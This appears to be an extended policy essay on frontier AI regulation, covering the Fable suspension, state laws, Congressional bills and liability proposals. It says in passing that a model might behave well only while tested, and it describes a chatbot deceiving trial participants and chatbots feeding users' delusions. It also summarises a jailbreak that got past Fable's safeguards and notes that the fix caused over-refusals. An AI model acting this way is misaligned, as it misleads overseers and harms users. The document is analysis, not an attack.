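That July, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, the most detailed case for regulation. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, reports to regulators, and some means of enforcement. One option was to require a licence to release or even develop a frontier model, though they warned that licensing could entrench the leading companies.

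Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law in September 2023. It would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body, and it would have allowed people harmed by AI to sue. Congress did not enact it. In 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill that would require developers to put advanced systems through a government testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day.

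President Biden acted without Congress in October 2023. His executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required companies to report to the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials no power to stop a release, so it was weaker than notification. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

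### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to take reasonable care.

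Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered expensive models whether or not they were used for anything risky, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill. Anthropic had said, after it was amended, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the focus on large developers but dropped the duty to take reasonable care. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains a frontier model must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model at release. Developers must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own published plan. The maximum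 fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

New York also narrowed its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and they removed the ban. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since passed a frontier safety law.

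### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and has separate rules for uses and for models. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements for data, accuracy and human oversight. Suppliers can usually do this assessment themselves, but an outside body must assess some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. AI inside a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing approval process. These requirements were to take effect in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone most of them to December 2027 or later.

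Developers of general-purpose models have had different duties since August 2025. They must document how they built the model and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. The developer can release the model without waiting for an answer, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model.

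The Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's output if the victim proved the fault and showed that it had probably influenced the output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new Product Liability Directive will help Europeans injured by defective AI, but only if the product reaches the market after the rules take effect on 9 December 2026. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so victims of an unfair loan decision must rely on other laws.

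China comes closer to requiring approval. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, and in practice they wait for registration before launching. The assessment is mostly about politically unacceptable content, so it resembles the Radio Commission's judgments about broadcasters more than it resembles a drug trial.

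### The American order of June 2026

The Trump administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, but in 2026 it began to worry about the hacking abilities of new models. An early draft of an executive order would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. One concern was that a voluntary review could turn into licensing. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that gave the government less time.

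Under section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which they choose together with officials. The framework is voluntary and sets out no power to object, so it is looser than the FDA's notification system for food packaging.

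Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under section 3, although the Federation of American Scientists describes it as forbidding mandatory licensing. Section 5 preserves whatever powers other laws give officials, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

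### The withdrawal of Claude Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Before the release, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

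Accounts differ on whether the American government had agreed to the release. Anthropic said it had received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had announced its plans to officials several times and they had not objected. A statute would distinguish approval from notification, but no statute defined the legal effect of either officials' approval or their silence in this case.

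On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 p.m., according to the Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a national security threat it did not describe.

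The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everybody that evening.

Anthropic later described the bypass in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders routinely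 ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that this bypass was minor. The government may still have been right to worry, because a bypass that exposed more of Mythos's abilities would have been much more dangerous, and officials had only a day or so to judge which kind this was.

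### The legal basis

The government sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

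The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a 2018 statute on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The firm questions whether either covered what Anthropic was doing. Customers use Fable over the internet and never receive a copy, and the department had told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A bill to bring remote access under export controls was still before Congress, which suggests legislators did not think the department already had that power.

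A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Any such plaintiff is at a disadvantage because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 statute from the usual rules on judicial review. In the 1990s, the appeals judges in *Bernstein* objected to export licensing of encryption software partly because courts could not review a refusal.

The department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June it withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if the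 company failed to meet these commitments.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. As a result, Fable refused more harmless requests from users doing ordinary programming.

### The government's account

Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. He said that Amodei had refused and that the government had then acted reluctantly (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In his letter, Lutnick identified the danger as use by military intelligence services in China, Russia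 or other countries of concern.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision followed from the government's own evaluation of the risks and denied that it rested on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards may still leave an unacceptable risk, but the government did not publish an evaluation showing how it weighed the safeguards against the remaining risk.

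Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, because the law did not require it. A congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Licensing without its safeguards

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the administration created a "licensing system in disguise", which was worse than an open one. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval, which it considers slow and vulnerable to political abuse. But a licensing agency created by Congress has to work within a statute, give public reasons, decide on technical grounds and allow appeals. Anthropic got its model back through private talks, and the public learned what the dispute was about mostly from news reports.

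Similar criticism came from elsewhere on the political spectrum. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as confirmation of this result, which its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order.

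OpenAI's case is in some ways better evidence of hidden licensing than Anthropic's. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had no public order to challenge. Altman said the process was not "optimal".

Cato also warns that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Kessler's testimony supports this, but cooperating did not protect Anthropic, which had taken part in testing before the release and still lost its model. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons.

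The government's best defence is that it had to act quickly, because an ordinary hearing could take months while attackers used the bypass. Under drug law, the health secretary can immediately suspend an approved drug that poses an imminent hazard, but the maker then gets a prompt hearing. Congress had given no agency a comparable power over AI models, so officials used an export law. That law could not reach American hackers, yet it cut off people in allied countries. A British member of parliament said that British hospitals had been using Fable.

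Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The administration finished its voluntary framework in August, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt, although their developers cannot recall them after release the way Anthropic recalled Fable.

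### Bills in Congress

Two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, defined as death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. This requirement is close to California's law, but the maximum fine would be $1 million a day, so a violation that lasted a year could bring fines of up to $365 million.

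In return, the draft would preempt state laws on developing AI models, but not on using them, for three years. The sponsors planned to move the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Car companies and pesticide makers had also wanted one national rule, but the federal laws they got either set standards for the product or required its approval. This draft would mostly replace state disclosure rules with federal ones.

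The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, focuses more on the largest developers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), a company's duties would increase with its size and depend on its spending on AI research and development. They include independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. An auditor could find that a company is breaking its own safety plan, but the company would not need the auditor's permission to release a model.

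The strongest proposal came from three senators: Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on their draft. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

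This would supply the court review and statutory basis that the Fable order lacked. It would be an approval system if companies had to wait for officials to act, and a notification system if they could release a model unless the government blocked it. Under notification, the burden would fall on the government, as it did for industrial chemicals before 2016. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

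The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Trump's opposition to regulation was one obstacle, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and take control in January 2027. None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any bill still pending when the new Congress meets will lapse. Obernolte would have to reintroduce his bill as a member of the minority, and Cruz will no longer chair the committee. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

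States can still legislate in the meantime, though the administration has tried to discourage them. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

While Congress debated, families were suing over deaths. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, for negligence and strict product liability. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company.

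In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her claims about the ideas it expressed. Courts have drawn the same line for social media. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the judge was not prepared to accept at that stage that they were speech. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

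In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company had designed the product defectively and failed to warn of its dangers. OpenAI denied causing the death and said Raine had broken its terms of use. That December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Adams was not the user, so the companies would find it harder to rely on terms her son had accepted.

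The plaintiffs in these cases know which product was involved and often have a full record of the conversations, so they have better evidence than most people who blame a chemical for a cancer. They still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death of someone who may already have been ill or in distress.

Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle the question that *Garcia* left open. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let victims, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective design, missing warnings and broken promises. Developers could not use their contracts to escape liability, as software companies usually do for financial losses. States could still give victims more protection. Durbin, a Democrat, is leaving the Senate in January, so the bill will have to be reintroduced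 with a new Democratic sponsor.

California has already made smaller changes to its liability law. Since January 2026, defendants there have not been able to avoid liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Another state law lets people sue companion chatbot companies that break its safety rules, such as the requirement to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

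### The suit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, and quoted company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

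The groups are using a court to prevent harm, as the *Chicago Tribune* did when it stopped a rival station from drowning out its broadcasts. But the *Tribune* could show that interference was already happening, and it asked the judge only to keep one station 50 kilohertz away. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs normally have to show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice. If the groups meet that requirement, the judge would have to decide which models are too advanced and what evidence of safety would let the companies resume work. A licensing agency would make those decisions under criteria set by Congress, but Congress has not set any.

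## Which of these features frontier AI has

Frontier AI combines features that belonged to different technologies in the earlier cases. Like the first nuclear power companies, its developers could not pay for the worst accidents they might cause, but they change their products as often as other software companies do. The table compares frontier AI in early December 2026 with the closest past case for each feature.

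| Feature | Frontier AI | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|
| Can the maker pay? | Yes for most injuries, no for the worst catastrophes | Nuclear reactors |
| Who is exposed? | Users, and people who never chose the product | Pesticides |
| Can victims trace the harm? | Usually to a chatbot they used, seldom to a model that helped a criminal | Cars for chatbots, exhaust fumes for crime |
| How many makers? | A few leaders, with others close behind | Aircraft in 1926 |
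| How established? | In everyday use, but each new model is a new product | Drugs in 1938 |
| Did industry want the law? | Developers disagree | Steamboats in 1852 |
| Disaster first? | Deaths of individual users, no single catastrophe | Cars in 1966 |
| A discrete thing to test? | Only until the next change | Other software |
| Do tests measure the danger? | Poorly for the worst harms | Aircraft, but only roughly |
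| Can outsiders see testing and development? | Mostly what developers choose or have to share | Industrial chemicals before 2016 |
| Can a regulator withdraw it? | Closed models yes, open models no | Encryption software |

### Everyday harms

Courts can already handle many of the injuries that chatbots cause. Someone who falls ill after following a chatbot's medical advice knows which product gave it, and a large developer can afford the damages. The two sides would mostly dispute how much the chatbot's design contributed to the injury, as they did in car cases after *Larsen*.

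In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes making the clearest of these cases easier to win. Under his proposal, if a model encourages a user to commit suicide or endorses a psychotic user's delusions, a jury could infer negligence from that behaviour alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful, as Congress required of steamboat owners after an explosion. Such a rule would help plaintiffs because expert witnesses may be hard to find. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers, and Ramakrishnan thinks many probably still have money invested in those companies.

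Lawsuits work less well when many people each lose a little. If a model's mistake about a tax rule costs a million users $200 each, the total loss is $200 million, but few of them would hire a lawyer over $200. The economic loss rule would also block many negligence claims for purely financial harm. Ramakrishnan would relax the rule when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as fraud.

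### Harm beyond the developer's means

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, perhaps by helping someone start a pandemic. The expected harm is $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million. Liability would give it no financial reason to spend $20 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk. Even a company worth $3 trillion would have an expected liability of only $300 million.

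The developer worth $100 billion would pay 1% of the damage, about the same share as the owner of a failed American reactor. Congress relied on licensing rather than liability for reactors.

When a developer cannot pay for all the damage it might cause, negligence may work better than strict liability. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model cautiously, with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or more profitably, with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might decide that the cautious release was reasonable care, and the developer would not be liable. If the developer has $500 billion, avoiding a 1% risk of losing it all is worth up to $5 billion. This gives it a real incentive to be cautious, but a smaller one than the $40 billion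 in expected damage that caution would prevent.

Liability can also make a developer more reckless after a disaster. A company that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit may rush out a riskier model, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries that this would speed up an already dangerous race.

### Bystanders and proof of cause

A criminal could use a model to break into a hospital's computers and harm patients who have never used AI. Like the neighbours of a sprayed field, these patients have no contract with the maker and cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer product.

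Victims may also be unable to show what harmed them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which system. Even if she does, she may have to work out whether to blame the developer, a company that modified the model or somebody else.

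In Shavell's theory, harm like this is a reason for regulation. But unlike the harm from asbestos exposure, the damage from AI-assisted crime usually appears quickly, and a company that runs a closed model may have a record of the criminal's requests to the model. If the criminal ran an open model on a private computer, the developer would have no such record.

Courts might also refuse to blame a developer for a criminal's actions, especially if they consider the crime unforeseeable. Developers' own warnings about misuse make it harder for them to argue that it was. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to reach different answers, as they have about gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

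Lawsuits cannot address some harms. For example, if a model spreads false rumours before an election, it may damage the whole country without giving any particular voter an injury to sue over.

### How many developers there are

A handful of companies build the most capable models, so a regulator could easily find those companies. But others are close behind. In a September ranking reproduced in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open or due to become open.

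Like frontier AI, aviation in the 1920s had a mix of established companies and small operators with little money, such as travelling pilots. Type approval suited the aircraft makers, but much of the danger came from the pilots. An AI licence for the leading developers could likewise leave out the people who modify and run open models.

Huber's theory suggests that an approval law would be easier to pass if it covered only new models, as the 1938 drug law covered only new drugs. Users would object to losing a model they rely on, but they would not know what a delayed model could have done for them. Developers are divided, and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 a year after asking for federal licensing.

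### A product that keeps changing

Even if approval is desirable, a regulator has to be able to run it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, described the conditions that make this possible for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and the companies responsible for it. It has tests that measure the danger, and it can tell whether a company has run them and whether anyone is developing products in secret. Insurers and doctors also help by discouraging the use of unapproved drugs. Carpenter and Ezell concluded that frontier AI might not yet meet these conditions but could later.

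A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, so the regulator can combine results from thousands of patients. But a developer can retrain an AI model, change its safeguards or connect it to new tools, and any of these may change how dangerous it is. Customers can modify models too, often without the expertise or information to test the result properly.

Regulators would have to decide whether a changed model counts as a new product that needs its own approval. Claude Fable, for example, returned in July with a new classifier. If every change needed approval, even urgent repairs would have to wait, but without that requirement a developer could turn an approved model into a dangerous one through a series of small changes. Aircraft regulators face the same choice, and they approved the 737 MAX by amending a certificate from 1967.

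The pace of AI development makes approval before sale harder. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and replaced it with Fable 5.2 as its best public model before the end of the year. A regulator that received Fable 5 in June and worked to the FDA's ten-month target for drugs would still have been reviewing it the following spring.

### Tests that miss the danger

Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage. They have studied it for decades and can count how many patients in a trial develop it. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic by counting past ones, because there have been none. Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the most important obstacle to requiring approval for frontier AI.

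Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Testers can only try what they think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn to behave well during tests but not afterwards.

The bypass that Amazon reported two days after Fable's release was apparently minor, but thousands of hours of testing had missed it.

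Unlike a drug maker, an AI developer can test its product millions of times without endangering anyone. This helps find rare accidents but gives less assurance against deliberate misuse. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then tell others how to do it.

Aircraft makers can use the failure rates of parts to calculate the risk of failures too rare to see in tests. AI developers have no comparable rates for the parts of a model, although researchers are trying to understand how models work internally.

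*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that models be safe and secure, because the risks are poorly understood. Regulators would watch closely how developers applied these principles and write more detailed rules as they learned. This avoids writing a bad test into law, but it leaves developers less certain about what they have to do. That uncertainty would matter more under an approval system, because a regulator could keep a model off the market without saying exactly what evidence would be enough.

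### Hidden tests and internal models

Drug companies cannot easily hide trials, because they must register drugs under study and need hospitals and doctors to take part. AI developers can run most of their tests privately on their own computers. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), this secrecy makes it difficult or impossible to check their safety claims.

Families suing OpenAI allege that it moved up the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to beat Google by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. These are allegations rather than findings, but they show that lawsuits can make public claims about testing that voluntary disclosure may not reveal.

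A legal duty to test would not be enough without inspectors. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to. Carpenter and Ezell contrast AI with banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

Development is also hard to see. A drug that a company never sells usually goes unused, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model for its own work, and a thief could copy it. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

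An approval rule that applied only at sale would not cover internal models. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability would not cover them either, though negligence would if one escaped and caused harm. American law already regulates the use of some technologies. The 1926 aviation law, for example, regulated flying. Nuclear licensing is a better precedent for internal models than drug approval, because a power company needs a licence to run a reactor even though it never sells one.

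Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This would help a future regulator learn what to look for, but the plan is voluntary, so the company could end it.

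### Open models

No developer can recall an open model the way Anthropic recalled Fable. Drugs and cars also stay in people's homes after a recall, but people can't copy them at almost no cost, as they can an open model.

Open models trail closed ones by a few months. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open model on 3 December 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months, a figure from the research group Epoch AI.

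If a regulator took ten months to review a closed model, people might be able to download an open model of similar ability before the regulator decided. Delaying the closed model might also delay the open one, because open developers can learn from closed models that are already on the market. But the gap between closed and open models leaves little time for a slow review to be useful unless it covers open models too.

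Many of the developers are outside the United States. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten important open releases since the start of 2025, nine from Chinese companies and one from OpenAI. An American approval law could stop American companies from offering these models, but not stop a Chinese company from posting the files online. The US government had a similar problem with encryption in the 1990s, when foreign companies already sold hundreds of encryption products. But training a frontier model takes far more computing power than writing an encryption program, so governments have a better chance of detecting it.

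Carpenter and Ezell think AI needs international rules more than drugs do, because its harms can spread across borders. They also argue that countries won't necessarily compete to have the weakest rules, since Europe once regulated drugs more loosely than America but then moved towards the American approach.

Controlling open models also has drawbacks. Ramakrishnan notes that releasing a model that is good at hacking might sometimes be right, if it helps defenders more than attackers. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

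### Computing thresholds

A regulator that cannot review every model needs a way to choose which ones to review. Lawmakers have mostly used the number of computing operations that went into training. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and cloud companies can notice a large training run on their machines.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. If training a model takes 10^26 operations today, training an equally capable one would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The model trained in two years would be below both California's threshold of 10^26 and the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

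Some leading models may already be below the Californian threshold. 凤凰网 reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) saw this as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that McCandlish wrote only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Even if they did, the threshold would miss some models that were at the frontier when released.

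A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator could cope with that more easily than the EPA could with 62,000 chemicals, but it would spend much of its time on models that newer ones had overtaken.

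In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed instead using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not measure the effects of the second stage, in which developers teach a model to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore do more of that training and stay within the limit.

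Regulators could instead decide which companies to cover by size, as California partly does with its revenue threshold. This would avoid some of the technical problems but miss a small company that adapted a powerful open model.

### The case for licensing

Anderljung and his co-authors made the case for regulation in 2023, but they thought a licence made sense only for the most dangerous AI activities, and only if weaker rules were not enough. A licence might have to cover development as well as release, because companies use models internally and thieves could steal them. They also warned that acting too early could lock in bad rules.

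Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, worked out how a licence could operate, using aircraft certification as a model.

1. A developer planning to train a model above a computing threshold would ask for permission to start. It would describe the model, predict its abilities and show how it would keep the model safe and secure.
2. During training, the developer would agree with the regulator on a list of requirements and a way to test each one.
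3. After training, the developer would run the tests and the regulator would check the results.
4. If the model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its release and for precautions afterwards.

An approval process that starts before training would cover models that developers use only internally as well as those they release. The agreed list of requirements could also be updated for a new kind of model faster than a statute could.

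Salvador acknowledges most of the difficulties, including secret internal use, the lack of reliable tests, the weakness of a computing threshold and the burden on American developers. In 2024 the rising cost of training seemed likely to keep the number of models small. McCandlish's statement makes that less reassuring, since a frontier model may need less computing than outsiders thought. The 737 MAX also shows a risk of this kind of certification, because a regulator that depends on the maker's judgment may repeat the maker's mistakes.

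### Weil's proposal for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil prefers liability because developers know more about their models than regulators do. If developers had to pay for all the risk they created, they would look for safety measures that no regulator had thought of. Weil therefore favours strict liability over negligence, which requires developers only to follow established practice.

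Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter catastrophes. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would total $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. The court therefore awards each victim another $20 million, so the developer pays for the risk as well as the injuries.

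That award reflects the full risk only if every such release leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten does, a developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. To correct for this, a court could multiply the award by ten, to $20 billion. But if only one in a hundred leads to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $200 billion, which a firm worth $100 billion could not pay. The proposal works best if small accidents usually come before big ones.

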